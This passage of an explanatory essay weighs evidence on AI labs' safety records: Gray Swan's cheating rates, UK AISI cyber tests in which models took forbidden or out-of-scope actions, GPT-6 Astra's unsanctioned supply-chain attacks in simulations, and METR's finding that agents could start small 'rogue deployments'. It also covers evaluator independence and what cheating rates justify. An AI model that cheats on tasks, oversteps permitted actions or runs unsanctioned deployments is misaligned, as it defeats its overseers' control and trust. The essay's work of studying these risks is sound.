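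Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that labs can't train on them, which also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the scenarios suit some models better than others. The published rate is the share of runs in which a model cheated and doesn't measure how much harm the cheating would have done. Gray Swan sells AI security services, and one of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and has chaired its safety committee. This doesn't show that Gray Swan favoured OpenAI, and Anthropic's models also did well. To be consistent, an Anthropic employee who dismissed the tracker because of Kolter's role at OpenAI would have to be equally suspicious of the index because of Tallinn.

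Cheating on routine tasks may be a sign of worse to come. Cawley (2026) makes this inference in the headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. InternetUA mentions research Anthropic published in August, in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously.

The two leaders look worse in cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules forbade. The Decoder reported that all the frontier models AISI tested tried to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but treated some violations as acceptable exceptions. AISI used another AI model to spot the cheating and warned that it may have missed some, so the true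 rates could be higher.

In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that the model took unauthorised actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The version that did well in Gray Swan's test came out two months later. OpenAI may have fixed the problem by then, or a model may rarely cheat on office tasks but still take unauthorised actions in a cyber exercise.

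### Checking what labs report about themselves

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, reads a lab's own report on the risks of its models and judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed, but only because of evidence that had appeared since. It found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate, partly because that evidence relied on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

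Anthropic's next report had a similar reception. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In both cases, outside reviewers were harder to satisfy than the lab itself.

METR has published far more about Anthropic than about its rivals, partly because Anthropic gave its critics access. METR's list of recent work includes several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports but only one review of OpenAI, which concerns the method behind tests of gpt-oss, an open model. OpenAI's staff can therefore quote much more expert criticism of Anthropic than Anthropic's staff can quote of OpenAI.

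The same problem affects evidence about scaling. In November METR found that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted this finding with Amodei's calls to slow down. This is a fair criticism of Anthropic, but without a similar measurement at OpenAI, it doesn't show that Anthropic is speeding up more than its rival.

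METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their best internal models. It concludes that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them very hard to stop. However, METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It let any of them drop out silently, and it sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solid nor central to its findings. METR explained that its work depends on good relations with the labs.

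METR is funded by donations, and the labs also give it free access to their models. The labs' control over what METR publishes has varied. Anthropic could have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it removed nothing. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions mean that rivals' staff have to take METR's word for the conclusions.

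Evaluators have tried to set rules for their own independence. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which rules out any payment that depends on the findings. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that METR staff would get nearly the same access as employees and agreed that evaluators should not own shares in a lab they assess. But Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the forum's more detailed standard leaves out recent employment at a lab, pending job offers and the hope of being invited back.

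Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have also drawn criticism for their ties to effective altruism. This movement encourages people to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and many of its members worry about AI catastrophe. Several of Anthropic's early investors and employees had similar ties. Evaluators who share a lab's fears may look for the dangers it has prepared for and overlook others, even if nobody pays them to.

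### What a cheating rate can justify

Suppose Alder's model cheats in 4% of test runs and Birch's in 50%, roughly the figures for Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7. Alder sells its model for unsupervised work, and customers give it a million tasks and catch half of the cheating with their own checks. Birch allows only 20,000 tasks, all under close supervision, and its checks catch 95% of the cheating.

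| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Cheating rate | 4% | 50% |
| Cases of cheating | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Cases nobody catches | 20,000 | 500 |

Birch's model cheats more than 12 times as often as Alder's, but Alder's release leads to 40 times as many undetected cases. If the two kinds of cheating are equally harmful, Birch's release is safer even though its model is worse. The comparison of releases could just as easily have favored Alder, and a test of the models alone would have given the same results.

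An Alder engineer who has seen only the two cheating rates could defend some criticisms of Birch but not others.

| What she says about Birch | Do the rates justify it? |
|---|---|
| Its model cheats more than ours on these tests | Yes |
| Its model would cheat more in customers' work | Probably, if the tests resemble that work |
| Its release did more harm than ours | No; that also depends on use, supervision and the damage per case |
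| It was reckless to release the model | No; that also depends on what Birch knew and what precautions it took |
| It was reckless to train a larger model | No; the rates don't show what risks Birch expected or how it prepared for them |

She could justify the charge of recklessness by showing that Birch had found the high rate in its own tests, then sold the model for unsupervised work without warning anyone. She would also have to accept the same charge against Alder if Alder had done this with an earlier model.

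A Google employee might condemn the release of Grok 4.7 because it cheated in 50.9% of Gray Swan's runs, but Google's own Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. Gray Swan published these figures after both models had come out, so neither lab could have used them when deciding whether to release, though each may have seen something similar in its own tests. To excuse Flash, the employee would need to identify a relevant difference, such as closer supervision or less access to other people's files, and check that it applied to Flash and not to Grok.
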